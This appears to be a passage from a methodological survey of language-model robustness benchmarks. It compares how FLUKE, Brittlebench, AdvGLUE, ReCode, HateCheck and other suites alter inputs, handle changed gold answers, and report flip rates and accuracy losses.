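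### Does GPT-4o have an advantage on its own tests?

GPT-4o wrote FLUKE's rewrites and was also one of the models tested on them. If its own phrasing is easier for it to process, the tests will overstate its robustness.

Otmakhova and colleagues found no correlation between how well a model produces a linguistic feature and how robust it is to that feature. In pronoun matching, for example, annotators accepted 93% of GPT-4o's rewrites into casual style but only 50% of its derivation rewrites. Yet its predictions flipped on 19.0% of the casual test items and only 4.1% of the derivation items.

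This doesn't settle the matter, because there are only 14 retain rates to compare. With so few, a correlation has to reach about 0.53 to be statistically significant, so the researchers could have missed a moderate one. There would also be no correlation if GPT-4o had an equal advantage on every type of change.

Comparing GPT-4o with models that didn't write the tests is more informative. Its average flip rate in pronoun matching was 12.7%, against 9.7% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 10.7% for Llama 3.1. It was also the least stable of the three in dialogue contradiction and entity recognition, but the most stable in sentiment analysis. These results don't suggest that writing the tests gave GPT-4o an advantage. However, flip rate is a poor measure of such an advantage, because a rewrite that leads GPT-4o to correct a wrong answer also counts as a flip and makes it look worse.

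The earlier version of the study, which separated gains from losses, did find signs of an advantage in entity recognition. GPT-4o was the only one of the six models to improve significantly after concept and conjunction changes. Otmakhova and colleagues suggest that names stood out as "alien" when GPT-4o had rewritten only the words around them. They saw no such pattern in the other three classification tasks, where the model has to consider the whole text, but they still advise caution about testing a model on changes that it wrote.

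Brittlebench mostly avoids the problem, since GPT-4o wrote the paraphrases but wasn't among the models tested. GPT-5 comes from the same company and might have shared any advantage, but it lost up to 5.7 points of accuracy on the paraphrases, while no other model lost more than about 1.2. These are single runs with GPT-5's reasoning set to minimal, so they don't rule out a small advantage. A better test would be to have two models from different companies each write a full set of changes and see whether each does better on its own set than on the other's.

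## When does a change to the input also change the right answer?

Whoever writes the altered text, someone still has to decide the correct answer, and the text alone doesn't determine it. For example, a typo might turn "the film was fantastic" into "the film was fantstic".

In sentiment analysis, the gold answer is positive with or without the typo. In spelling correction, the correct output is also the same either way, "the film was fantastic", but the model now has to find and fix an error, whereas before it only had to leave the sentence alone. A model that fails to do this is bad at spelling correction, and there isn't much point in calling that a lack of robustness. If the instruction is to copy the sentence exactly, the correct output now contains the typo, and a model that writes "fantastic" gets it wrong.

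Copying the input exactly can also be a mistake. When models copied Brittlebench's split words into their programs, as a copying task would have required, the programs crashed.

In symbols, let g_T(x) be the gold answer to input x in task T, and let c(x) be the input after the change. An invariance test is valid only if

g_T(c(x)) = g_T(x)

Whether a change to the input also changes the right answer depends on the task and the particular input, so nobody can tell by looking at the change alone. For example, one IFEval prompt asks for a fourth paragraph that starts with the word "elm". Otmakhova and colleagues kept a rewrite that changed "start" to "commence" because the required output was still the same. Replacing "elm" would also have changed only one word, but the model would then have had to start the paragraph with a different word.

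Sometimes the task description specifies which changes to ignore. FLUKE instructed the crowd workers who labelled film reviews to ignore typos and odd wording and judge only the sentiment. Those instructions would make no sense for a spelling task, where a typo can change the right answer.

### How often the label changes

For the classification tasks, Otmakhova and colleagues compared the workers' labels for the rewrites with the original labels, which the workers hadn't seen. They published rates for eight of the 68 combinations of task and change, presumably because labels rarely changed in the other 60.

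| Task | Change | Label changed | Majority rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | Negation | 53% | 84% |
| Dialogue contradiction | Negation | 41% | 80% |
| | Swapped grammatical roles | 33% | 81% |
| Pronoun matching (coreference) | Negation | 49% | 79% |
| | Swapped grammatical roles | 82% | 91% |
| Entity recognition | Swapped grammatical roles | 94% | 67% |
| | Names and places from other regions | 100% | 59% |
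| | Added conjunction | 100% | 63% |

The last column is the measure of agreement among workers described in the previous section.

A simple rule such as "add a negation and reverse the label" would be wrong for nearly half the film reviews. Double negation often leaves the opinion unchanged, and a "not" can apply to a part of the sentence that has little to do with the opinion. Other cases are vague. The workers' instructions give "It's not the ultimate depression-era gangster movie" as an example of a negative review, but also describe its sentiment as unclear. Workers could also answer "Neutral" or "Not sure", and the researchers rejected rewrites that got those answers. The rates therefore cover only rewrites with a reasonably clear label, and the test tends to exclude lukewarm reviews, which are fairly common in real life.

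Swapping roles matters most in pronoun matching. In "Billy beat Tommy because he was stronger", "he" refers to Billy, but after a swap it refers to Tommy. In a dialogue, a swap changes who did what but only sometimes creates or removes a contradiction.

The 94% for entity recognition is more surprising, because both names still refer to people when "Bob sued Bill" becomes "Bill sued Bob". The label probably changes because the gold answer is a list of pieces of text, and swapping the names changes their order or position in the list. Similarly, when "Anna" becomes "Dongxin", the correct answer has to contain the new name, but it is still a person's name. The percentages in the table therefore don't measure the same thing, since a label change in sentiment analysis means that the opinion has reversed, while in entity recognition it may only mean that the names in the list have changed or moved.

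Agreement on entity recognition was also low, at 59% to 67%. Workers had to choose among eight types of entity and decide where each name began and ended, so they had many more ways to disagree than in a two-label task. Their majority votes still became the answer key. If a model is right about every item before and after the change, but 5% of the new gold answers are wrong, its flip rate will be about 5%. Names and places from other regions had the lowest agreement and the highest average flip rate in entity recognition, 25.8% across the eight models, ranging from BERT to GPT-5. Some of that apparent instability may come from errors in the answer key.

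The table also shows that FLUKE's negation test is an answer-changing test for about half the items and an invariance test for the other half. In the tasks with two labels, a model that ignored negation and always repeated its old answer would have a flip rate equal to the label-change rate, which is 49% in pronoun matching and 41% in dialogue contradiction. The actual averages were 24.4% and 30.0%. The models therefore did much better than one that ignores negation in pronoun matching, but the gap was fairly small in dialogue contradiction. The averages don't show whether the flips occurred on items whose label changed or on the others, and these are different faults. Reporting the two groups separately would show this without further testing.

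### Kept, relabelled or rejected

In the maths problems, a one-word change can leave the answer the same, alter it or make the problem unsolvable. Otmakhova and colleagues checked these themselves.

One of the retained problems is rewritten in Singlish. Paisley runs 4 miles, and Reggie runs five times as far, which is 3 miles farther than Lynn. So Reggie runs 20 miles and Lynn runs 17. The rewrite ends "Lynn run how many miles?", and the answer is still 17.

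One relabelled problem is about a class of 12 boys and 12 girls. In the original, one-third of the girls and one-fourth of the boys are on varsity, and the question is how many students are not. Four girls and three boys are on the team, so the answer is 17. The rewrite asks the same question but says that one-third of the girls and one-fourth of the boys are *not* on varsity, so the answer becomes 7. A model that still answers 17 may have missed the "not", or may have memorized the original problem, which is public.

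The researchers rejected the blue-bird problem mentioned in the previous section. In the original, three trees have 7 blue birds each, two have 4 each and one has 3, which makes 32. The edited version calls the last group "sprat birds", so the total number of blue birds is 32 if sprat birds are blue and 29 if they aren't. The researchers treat "sprat" as a made-up word, although it is the name of a small fish. If they had kept this item with 32 as its gold answer, an answer of 29 would have been counted as a flip even though it came from a sensible reading.

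Relabelling an IFEval prompt means changing how the output is checked. One prompt requires a résumé with fewer than 10 words in all capitals, and the rewritten prompt requires more than 10. A résumé with six passes the first check and fails the second.

### Three ways to protect the answer key

FLUKE relies on people to work out the new answers, so it can include negation and other changes that affect meaning. This is a big advantage, but the method requires human labour, and the answer key is only as good as the agreement among the people who produced it.

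Brittlebench avoids relabelling by admitting only changes that should keep the gold answer. Romanou and colleagues judge meaning by the task, so they allow changes in style or formality. They also allow changes that completely alter how a model splits the text into tokens, since a user would expect the same answer. Their safeguards include keeping typos out of equations.

The evidence that this works is that GPT-5 judged 99.8% of the questions it checked to have kept all the crucial information. The few failures it found were in only two benchmarks and two types of change. The three experts who labelled a smaller sample agreed with each other 89% of the time and with GPT-5 94% of the time.

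The 94% agreement with the experts may mean that GPT-5 missed most of the damaged questions. GPT-5 objected to only about one item in 500, so if it disagreed with the experts on 6% of items, nearly all of those must be questions that the experts considered damaged and GPT-5 accepted. The share of damaged questions could therefore be nearer 6% than 0.2%, at least if the 94% refers to the basic yes-or-no judgement. A model that dropped from 79% correct to guessing among four options on these questions would lose about three points of accuracy from the damage alone. For comparison, Claude Opus 4.5, a 2025 model that got 79% on the unaltered benchmarks, lost 4.3 points to typos. The check also leaves out the two generation benchmarks, GSM8K and HumanEval.

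A third approach is to generate a lot of altered text and discard most of it. In *Adversarial GLUE*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021) ran automatic attacks on five tasks from the GLUE benchmark. They filtered the results automatically, then had five crowd workers label each remaining attack. They kept an attack only if at least four workers agreed on a label and it matched the original. Only about one in ten of the generated attacks ended up in the resulting benchmark, AdvGLUE.

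According to the paper's abstract, around 90% of attacks changed the meaning or misled the human annotators. That figure overstates the problem because automatic filters removed 60–80% of the attacks before anyone read them. Some were removed for changing too many words, but others for fooling only one of the three models tested, which doesn't make an attack invalid. Of the attacks that annotators read, 30–40% failed because the annotators disagreed, and a further 20–30% because the label had changed. So roughly half or more of those attacks were unsuitable as invariance tests. The proportion would probably be much lower for ordinary typos, since these attacks search for damaging changes.

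The losses also varied by task. Filtering removed an average of 86% of the attacks in sentiment analysis and 96% in duplicate-question detection. For one method that swaps in synonyms, the figures were 91% and 97%, while for a method based on typos, both were about 90%. Some attacks were removed because they didn't fool several models, so these figures don't measure validity alone. But they fit the idea that a near-synonym is more likely to change the right answer when the task is to decide whether two questions mean the same thing.

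Wang and colleagues made some exclusions by hand for similar reasons. They added random web links and phrases such as "and true is true" to four of the tasks, but not to duplicate questions, since this might affect whether the questions are equivalent. They also left out CoLA, the GLUE task of judging whether a sentence is grammatical, because it had no well-defined automatic attacks. In that task, the model has to judge how the sentence is written.

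Even strict human filtering lets odd items through. One published example asks which people you've never met have "infected" your life the most, where the original said "influenced". The gold answer is still that this is equivalent to a question about who has had the greatest influence on your life. Presumably the workers took "infected" for a slip. A model that takes the word literally and answers "not equivalent" counts as fooled, even though it's hard to call that answer wrong.

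### Keeping the two kinds of test apart

FLUKE's negation scores mix invariance tests with answer-changing tests, but *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models*, a broad benchmark from 2022, keeps them separate. Its invariance tests apply automatic changes, such as typos and altered capitalization, to question answering, information retrieval and text classification, and keep the original answers. It does not apply these changes to summarization.

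The answer-changing tests use contrast sets, which are existing test items that people have edited by hand so that the correct answer changes. They cover only two datasets, BoolQ (yes-or-no questions about a passage) and IMDB (film reviews), because few others had contrast sets at the time. The stated difficulty is that no general procedure produces both an altered text and its new answer. Both datasets also have only two possible answers. The invariance tests cover most of the benchmark's main tasks, and this difference in coverage fairly reflects how much more work answer-changing tests take to make.

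### When a model ignores too much

The imbalance matters more because research on images suggests that models that pass invariance tests can't be trusted to notice changes that alter the right answer. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, distinguish two failures. A model can be too sensitive, changing its answer when the right answer stays the same, or too invariant, keeping its answer when the right answer changes.

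In one example from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, changing 20 pixels turns an image of a 3 into what people see as a 5. Models trained to ignore small changes still classify it as a 3.

A robustness proof can be correct and still guarantee a wrong answer, because it guarantees that the model will keep the original label even if the change to the image makes a different label correct. One digit classifier came with a proof that, for 87% of the test images, no change of up to 0.4 per pixel (on a brightness scale from 0 to 1) could move it from the correct label. Tramèr and colleagues made 100 altered images within that limit, many of which looked like different digits to people. The model gave the original label for 96% of them but agreed with the human labels for only 63% (the paper's introduction says 60%). On 50 images altered by hand, it agreed with people 12% of the time.

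Models built for robustness can miss changes that alter the right answer. When changing a few pixels made people see a different digit, an ordinary classifier agreed with them 80% of the time, while five models built for robustness agreed between 27% and 58% of the time. All six models classified 99% of unaltered digits correctly, so their ordinary accuracy did not reveal this problem. In a separate experiment, training a model to ignore larger changes made it worse at noticing those that altered the right answer.

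The cause is how the training defines a small change. For any image, some smallest change alters the right answer. A model that learns to ignore only changes smaller than this may still react to larger harmless ones, such as a slight shift of the whole digit, but a model that learns to ignore larger changes will also ignore the one that alters the answer. A measure of distance that always put inputs with the same answer closer together than inputs with different answers would avoid this problem. Tramèr and colleagues prove that constructing such a measure is as hard as solving the task itself, because one could use it to label any new input correctly by finding the nearest labelled example.

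The proof applies beyond images, and text has the same difficulty. "No one loves dogs" differs from "everyone loves dogs" only in its subject, while "dogs are loved by everyone" rearranges the whole sentence. A limit on edits that is loose enough to allow the passive will also allow the negation. Robustness suites use such limits anyway. Otmakhova and colleagues discard rewrites that alter more characters than expected, and AdvGLUE drops word-level attacks that alter more than 15% of the words. Romanou and colleagues also report that a language model's numerical representations of the original and altered questions had an average similarity of 0.962, where 1 is the maximum. These checks help catch rewrites that stray far from the original, but they can't show that the answer is still the same, because a sentence and its negation can also score as very similar.

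It is less clear how far the experimental results apply to language models. The experiments used small image classifiers, most of them designed specifically to resist small changes, and nobody trained GPT-5 or Claude in quite that way. The risk would be greater if developers began to train language models against invariance suites, because a model can improve its score on such a suite by giving less weight to small words, including "not", which can change the right answer.

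### What the safe changes leave out

No change to the input keeps the right answer the same in every possible task, because exact copying requires a different output whenever the input changes. In practice, "safe in every task" means safe in all the tasks the designers chose, so a change is excluded if it alters the right answer in any of them. Removing every change with a published label-change rate from FLUKE would remove four of the 17: negation, swapped roles, names from other regions and added conjunctions. Added conjunctions would be removed only because of entity recognition, even though they don't change the answers to the maths problems.

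Those four include the change with the highest average flip rate in at least four of FLUKE's six tasks. More importantly, none of the remaining changes would catch a model that overlooks a "not" or confuses who sued whom. Such a model could get a perfect score on a suite of safe changes, and so could a model that gave the same answer to every question.

This loss is acceptable for someone who only wants to know whether typos and spacing affect a model's answers, and the approach does save work. Anyone who wants to claim that a model responds to what a text means will also need answer-changing tests, with correct answers that people have worked out for each task. Even a hundred negated items per task would expose a model that ignores negation completely, as long as their results are reported separately from the typo results.

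## Do the same changes cause failures in every task?

No, the same change can have very different effects on different tasks. When Otmakhova and colleagues put sentences into the passive, models' answers switched between right and wrong on 26.2% of pronoun-matching items but only 2.6% of maths problems. Romanou and colleagues also got very uneven results with Brittlebench. The two studies' results seem to conflict, though, on whether typos do more harm than rewording.

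### FLUKE's results by task

The table gives the average flip rate (in %) for each type of change. The averages for maths and instruction following cover five models: GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3.1 405B, GPT-5 and DeepSeek R1. The averages for the four classification tasks also include BERT, GPT-2 and T5, which are small, older models trained separately for each task. All eight models date from 2025 or earlier.

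| Type of change | Entity recognition | Pronoun matching | Dialogue contradiction | Sentiment | Maths | Instruction following |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spelling | 5.0 | 5.5 | 4.5 | 2.1 | 0.8 | 5.8 |
| Capitalization | 11.5 | 7.6 | 3.1 | 2.5 | 2.2 | 9.1 |
| Punctuation | 7.8 | 2.5 | 3.5 | 1.5 | 1.4 | 8.7 |
| Derivation | 4.6 | 3.2 | 3.2 | 3.9 | – | – |
| Compounds | 4.3 | 4.8 | 4.9 | 3.8 | – | – |
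| Passive voice | 7.7 | 26.2 | 6.6 | 6.8 | 2.6 | 9.8 |
| Grammatical role | 9.3 | 21.9 | 13.7 | 5.7 | – | – |
| Conjunction | 9.3 | 6.8 | 4.1 | 2.1 | 1.4 | 8.6 |
| Concept | 6.5 | 9.2 | 6.1 | 4.1 | 1.8 | 8.3 |
| Negation | 7.4 | 24.4 | 30.0 | 19.1 | 12.8 | 23.2 |
| Discourse markers | 4.2 | 9.8 | 4.9 | 4.3 | – | – |
| Appraisal | 5.4 | 6.6 | 7.4 | 14.1 | 0.6 | 7.1 |
| Casual style | 8.8* | 15.8 | 7.2 | 5.5 | 4.0 | 11.0 |
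| Dialect (Singlish) | 8.5 | 15.8 | 11.1 | 6.5 | 3.0 | 12.8 |
| Old-fashioned words | 4.8 | 5.8 | 4.2 | 3.5 | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| Names from other regions | 25.8 | 8.2 | 12.4 | 6.0 | 4.0 | 10.8 |
| Length | 11.8* | 15.3 | 5.6 | 3.0 | 2.0 | 12.2 |
| Average | 8.4 | 11.1 | 7.8 | 5.6 | 2.9 | 10.5 |

The starred figures are doubtful. In entity recognition, BERT, GPT-2 and T5 each have the same flip rate and confidence interval for length as for casual style, which looks like a copying error. The other five models average 11.4% for length and 6.6% for style. Elsewhere in the table, gaps of two or three points may mean little, since each test has only about 100 items.

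### Why the tasks differ

Capital letters matter in entity recognition because English names start with them. When the capitals changed, Llama 3.1's predictions flipped on 15.3% of entity recognition items but only 3.0% of sentiment analysis items. BERT is an odd exception, since its predictions flipped on 0.9% of items in entity recognition and none in sentiment analysis or dialogue. A version of BERT that converts all text to lower case would give results like these, but Otmakhova and colleagues list a case-sensitive version, and its predictions flipped on 15.2% of pronoun items.

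In entity recognition, swapping in names from other regions produces the highest flip rate, but in most cases the unfamiliar names made the entities easier for the models to find. The flip rate counts these improvements as instability. Names hardly matter in a maths problem, but changing names, currencies and similar details still flipped Llama 3.1's result on 7% of problems.

The passive probably causes failures in pronoun matching because it changes the order of the names. "Billy beat Tommy because he was stronger" becomes "Tommy was beaten by Billy because he was stronger", and a model that tends to pick the first name will switch from Billy to Tommy. Otmakhova and colleagues didn't test this explanation. The weakness may be shrinking in newer models, since the three older models changed their answers on 37.2% of items on average, the five newer ones on 19.6%, and GPT-5 on 9.5%.

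Adding emotional words (appraisal) has the most effect in sentiment analysis, where they compete with the opinion already in the sentence, and almost none in maths. Negation does the most damage in dialogue, where Otmakhova and colleagues think models compare the words of the last line with those of earlier lines instead of working out whether the lines are consistent. In entity recognition, negation has slightly less effect than the average change, presumably because a "not" doesn't affect which words are names.

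The study attributes the failures on negated maths problems to memorization, but a model that missed the "not" would also give the original problem's answer. The study doesn't report how many of the wrong answers match that original answer.

Almost every change disturbs instruction following, even replacing "please repeat" with "please be so nice as to repeat". Models sometimes confused the capital letters in a prompt with the prompt's instructions about capital letters. Part of the instability may be ordinary variation between runs, since a long answer can easily break a constraint by chance.

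Otmakhova and colleagues call the patterns for entity recognition and pronoun matching "almost orthogonal", meaning nearly unrelated. The rank correlation between the two patterns roughly supports this. It measures how similarly two lists order the same things, from 1 for the same order to −1 for the reverse. Without the two doubtful rows, it is about 0.34, which is too weak to distinguish from zero with 15 types of change.

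The correlation is much higher between other tasks, at 0.88 for maths and instruction following and 0.80 for pronoun matching and maths. So a change that does relatively more harm in one task often does relatively more harm in another, even when the tasks differ greatly in overall instability. Entity recognition is the clearest exception.

### Do bigger models, reasoning or warnings help?

Otmakhova and colleagues tested whether model size matters by running the maths tests on three sizes of Llama 3.1. The average flip rate fell from 10.8% with 8 billion parameters to 4.2% with 70 billion, then rose slightly to 5.5% with 405 billion. Their conclusion that size helps only with superficial changes seems too strong, because between the two smaller models the rate fell from 12% to 1% for concept changes and from 16% to 6% for casual style. Negation was the exception, with flip rates of 22%, 17%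 and 18% from the smallest model to the largest.

The two reasoning models, GPT-5 and DeepSeek R1, were the most stable in maths but the least stable of the five newer models in entity recognition. Warning GPT-5 about the type of change didn't help much. Its flip rate fell by 1.9 points in entity recognition but rose by 1.5 in instruction following, where the model sometimes treated the warning as one of the constraints.

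### Brittlebench's results

The October 2026 version of Brittlebench gives these accuracy losses in percentage points. Each is an average over six multiple-choice benchmarks for the most damaging change in the family.

| Model | Original accuracy | Word-level | Padding | Augmentation | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78.6 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5 (minimal reasoning) | 74.0 | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
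| Llama 3.1 8B | 43.5 | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

Changes in the same family can have very different effects. Llama lost 21.6 points when Romanou and colleagues put five quotation marks at each end of the prompt, but only 3.6 with spaces and 3.3 with line breaks. The study's headline figure of about 21% seems to come from the quotation-mark result alone. Adding a persona lowered Llama's score by 14.8 points, while adding an explanatory paraphrase raised it by 1.8. Llama's figure for paraphrase is zero, although all three kinds of paraphrase made it more accurate.

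Some of the losses may come from answers that the scoring program failed to extract. In a side analysis of Claude Opus 4.5, Romanou and colleagues excluded the questions where this happened. Typos, missing common words and extra spaces then lowered the model's score by an average of 2.8 points, or 2.4 if it reasoned step by step. In the main results, the same three changes lowered its score by 5.1 points. The comparison is loose because the side analysis pools all questions, while the main results give each benchmark equal weight.

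Losses also vary among multiple-choice benchmarks. When Romanou and colleagues resampled the six benchmarks, the 95% interval for GPT-5's loss from word-level changes ran from 4.1 to 17.2 points. Typos lowered Claude's MMLU score by about 2 points, less than half its average loss across the six benchmarks.

In MMLU and GPQA, more than half the variation in correctness came from changes to the prompt, while in the other four benchmarks most of it came from differences in question difficulty. Romanou and colleagues suggest that models have become about as good as each other at MMLU and GPQA, so they now differ mostly in how they react to wording. For GPQA, which has graduate-level science questions, guessing seems at least as likely an explanation, because a model that doesn't know the answer may well pick a different letter after any small change.

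The contrast is sharper in the two generation benchmarks. These are the accuracies for the two models that Romanou and colleagues tested on them:

| Model and task | Original | Word-level | Padding | Augmentation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-32B, code | 37.2 | 0.9 | 30.7 | 17.8 |
| Qwen-32B, maths | 65.1 | 50.2 | 20.5 | 53.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, code | 47.6 | 1.8 | 36.8 | 40.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, maths | 53.8 | 50.5 | 49.2 | 65.6 |

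Word-level changes ruin the code because models copy the broken words into their programs, but they lower Llama's maths score by only about 3 points. Padding does the most harm to Qwen in maths, where it lowers the score by 45 points, and does rather little harm to Llama. Augmentation, which adds a persona or an emotional phrase, raised Llama's maths score by 12 points. Such additions seem unlikely to improve arithmetic that much, so perhaps they only made the answers easier for the scoring program to read.

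Two changes together can lower accuracy far more than one. When Romanou and colleagues combined changes in pairs, Qwen3-8B's accuracy on MMLU dropped by as much as 45%, and the size of the drop depended on which change they applied first. They tested pairs only with this model and benchmark, so it isn't clear whether other tasks show the same pattern.

*LANTERN* (Kodavali and Singh, 2026) tests small open models on multiple choice and instruction following, but doesn't make the same changes in both. In multiple choice, it puts typos in 10%, 30% or 50% of the words in a question, or alters the answer options. In instruction following, it changes the constraints, for example asking for exactly four responses instead of two. Comparing the scores therefore can't show that typos matter more in one task than in the other.

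### Do the changes reorder the models?

A change that lowers every model's score by five points does not change their ranking. Romanou and colleagues found that a single change altered the ranking in 63% of cases. This figure covers only the six open-weight models (three Qwen and three Llama) and counts any change in ranking, even a swap between two adjacent models with nearly equal scores.

Rank correlations give a better idea of how much the order changes. Without worked examples in the prompt, the average correlation ranged from 0.63 for added line breaks to 0.91 for spaces around punctuation, with typos at 0.82. With six models, swapping two adjacent models lowers the correlation from 1 to 0.94, so 0.82 corresponds to about three such swaps. The order was generally more stable with worked examples.

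Averaging over the six multiple-choice benchmarks removes much of the reordering. Nine of the 15 changes, including typos, leave the six models in the same order by average score. Each of the other six changes swaps two adjacent models. In four cases these are Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 70B, which start only 1.7 points apart. Ranking changes are therefore a greater concern for someone choosing a model for one task than for someone comparing overall averages.

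This helps explain a result that seems to contradict Brittlebench. In *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*, Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o mini to write five paraphrases of each question in six multiple-choice benchmarks, and tested 34 models. Scores fell significantly, but the models' rankings stayed relatively stable.

The models' average accuracy on the original benchmarks ranged from 24% to 87%, and six models scored about 24%, no better than guessing among four options. Paraphrasing is unlikely to lift those six above the best models, so the overall ranking can stay stable while models with similar scores swap places. Lunardi and colleagues also tested only paraphrases, not the quotation marks and line breaks that reordered models most in Brittlebench.

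The drop in scores that Lunardi and colleagues report may be partly due to a problem with the paraphrased questions. They used GPT-4o mini to write the paraphrases and told it to complete any sentence fragment "in a natural way". But 28% of their questions come from HellaSwag, where the task is to choose which of four endings best continues an unfinished passage. If the paraphrase finishes the passage, the correct ending may no longer fit. They validated their paraphrases, but results without HellaSwag would be a useful check.

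### Is rewording worse than typos?

Otmakhova and colleagues conclude that natural, fluent changes generally do more damage than corrupting the text. In Brittlebench, the worst word-level change hurt every model in the main results more than the worst paraphrase did.

The averages behind the first conclusion aren't comparable. Judging by the arithmetic, FLUKE's "all tasks" figures for spelling, capitals and punctuation cover only dialogue, sentiment and maths. They leave out entity recognition and instruction following, where capitals and punctuation matter most. The figures for casual style leave out dialogue and sentiment instead. Here are the averages for the five newer models, as published and over all six tasks:

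| Type of change | As published | All six tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Spelling | 2.2 | 3.9 |
| Capitalization | 2.5 | 5.5 |
| Punctuation | 2.0 | 4.4 |
| Passive voice | 4.3 | 8.3 |
| Concept | 3.9 | 6.4 |
| Casual style | 9.1 | 7.5 |
| Dialect | 9.8 | 8.8 |
| Negation | 19.3 | 19.0 |

The gap narrows but doesn't disappear, and it doesn't depend on negation. Passive voice, concept, style and dialect changes, which mostly keep the meaning, average 7.8%, compared with 4.6% for the first three rows. Rewording did more damage in every task except entity recognition. The gap was widest in pronoun matching and only about 1.4 points in maths.

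However, neither study keeps the amount of change constant. FLUKE usually misspells one word per item and Brittlebench misspells about half the words, while a rewrite in Singlish can alter most of a sentence. When Romanou and colleagues tested Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3-32B with increasing numbers of typos, accuracy fell fairly steadily.

The scores also measure different things. If paraphrasing makes a model miss some questions it had answered correctly and correctly answer just as many it had missed, Brittlebench reports no loss, while FLUKE's flip rate counts all of these changes. Heavy typos make questions harder to read, so they probably mostly turn right answers into wrong ones. They would therefore look worse than paraphrases in Brittlebench even if both changed the same number of answers.

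Llama 3.1 8B and 70B gained between 1.8 and 3.2 points on the paraphrases, which fits the idea that GPT-4o's standardized wording makes questions easier. But GPT-4o also wrote FLUKE's rewrites, so machine writing alone can't explain the disagreement. FLUKE often prompted GPT-4o for less standard language, such as slang or Singlish, and that may matter more.

GPT-5 doesn't fit the idea, since it lost between 4.6 and 5.7 points on the paraphrases. It lost an average of 5.0 points over the three kinds of paraphrase and 5.5 over the six word-level changes, so both families lowered its score by about the same amount. The published table makes them look further apart because it compares the worst of the six word-level changes with the worst of the three kinds of paraphrase.

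The choice of tasks probably matters too, since Brittlebench has nothing like pronoun matching, the task where rewording did the most damage in FLUKE. The evidence suggests that many typos hurt more than a tidy paraphrase and that extensive rewording hurts more than a single typo, but it doesn't support a general ranking of typos and rewording. A fairer test would apply similar amounts of each to the same questions and count gains and losses separately. Both suites already use GSM8K's maths problems, but Romanou and colleagues don't report paraphrase results for them.

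## What do tests built for one task find that a general suite misses?

Tests built for one task find failures that someone would only think to look for after learning how the task works. For example, a hate-speech filter may flag people who quote abuse in order to condemn it, and adding typos to the inputs or paraphrasing them would not reveal that. But tests for one task also find many failures that a general suite would have found with less setup work.

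### Code generation

A model that writes code usually gets a function's name and a short description of it in English (the docstring). *ReCode* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2022) alters such prompts in more than 30 ways. Ten are changes to the docstring, such as typos and synonyms, taken from NL-Augmenter, a general library of text changes. Others change the function's name, for example from "remove_lowercase" to "removeLowercase". The remaining tests rewrite the first half of a correct program without changing what it does, then give it to the model to complete. Some rewrites affect syntax, such as turning a "for" loop into a "while" loop, renaming a variable or adding code that never runs. Others affect only layout, such as blank lines and tabs.

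The researchers scored each program by running it against the benchmark's own tests. They made five random versions of each change, and a model passed an item only if it wrote a correct program for every version of every change in the category. The table gives the average relative drop (the loss of score divided by the original score) for nine models on two sets of short programming problems.

| What changed | HumanEval | MBPP |
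|---|---|---|
| Docstring | 61% | 75% |
| Function name | 42% | 47% |
| Code syntax | 73% | 93% |
| Code layout | 43% | 46% |

The nine models are versions of CodeGen, InCoder and GPT-J, all from 2022 or earlier, so the figures are only of historical interest. The strict scoring also makes the losses look large. A category with six changes has up to 30 versions of each item, and a model with an independent 10% chance of failing on each version would pass all 30 only about 4% of the time. But the strict scoring doesn't explain why syntax changes did the most damage, since the docstring category has more changes.

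A general text suite could have found the docstring failures, because the changes came from a general library. It couldn't have found the syntax failures, since rules for rewriting English don't turn one loop into an equivalent one. Even the docstring changes needed adapting, because the library could turn "a[][]" into "[a][]". Wang and colleagues therefore used a parser to find the names in each program and protect them. Similar protection might have kept some of the Brittlebench programs from failing.

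### Hate speech detection

To design *HateCheck*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2020) reviewed earlier research and interviewed 21 staff who deal with online hate at 16 British, German and American non-profit organisations. From this, they listed 59 abilities that a hate-speech detector might need. They kept 29 that they could test with short English texts and clear answers. They left out humour, for example, because whether a joke is hateful depends on the reader's values.

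Of the 29 tests, 18 contain hateful texts and 11 contain harmless texts that resemble them. A wrong label counts as a failure. The researchers tested two BERT models and two commercial services, Google Jigsaw's Perspective and Two Hat's SiftNinja. These are the accuracies (in %) on five of the tests:

| Test | Correct label | BERT models | Perspective | SiftNinja |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open hate ("I hate [group]") | hateful | 88.6 and 90.7 | 98.6 | 7.9 |
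| Swapped letters ("I haet [group]") | hateful | 69.9 and 58.6 | 88.7 | 11.3 |
| Negated hate ("No [group] deserves to die") | not hateful | 12.8 and 12.0 | 3.8 | 96.2 |
| Quoting hate to condemn it | not hateful | 26.6 and 32.9 | 15.6 | 79.8 |
| Reclaimed slurs | not hateful | 39.5 and 33.3 | 28.4 | 18.5 |

SiftNinja labelled most texts as not hateful, including 92% of the openly hateful ones, so its score of 96.2% on negated hate isn't evidence that it can handle negation. The same tendency would have made it look very stable in an invariance test with typos.

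A general suite could have found some of these failures, since five of the 29 tests are about spelling. A general negation test like FLUKE's would probably have exposed the failures on negated hate, if people had relabeled the changed sentences. But neither FLUKE nor Brittlebench puts a hateful sentence inside another that condemns it. Röttger and colleagues included such a test partly because several interviewees had complained that moderation systems flag people for calling out abuse. Writing tests of reclaimed slurs also requires knowing which groups use a word about themselves, and how.

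Tests this specific may not carry over to another language. *Multilingual HateCheck* (2022) covers ten languages but leaves out reclaimed slurs and harmless words that look like slurs, because most of the languages have no direct equivalents. The models in the table are old, but researchers are still working on the problem. *Policy Over Purpose* (2026), for example, audits how language models moderate reclaimed slurs.

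### Clinical questions

In *Same Patient, Different Words, Different Diagnosis?*, Alkaeed, Qayyum and colleagues (2026) tested whether models give the same answer when a medical question is reworded. They had GPT-4o-mini reword 200 multiple-choice questions from the MedQA and DiagnosisQA datasets in ten ways each, and kept the answer options the same. They tested 16 open models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, which is small for 2026. Nine of them are medical versions of general models.

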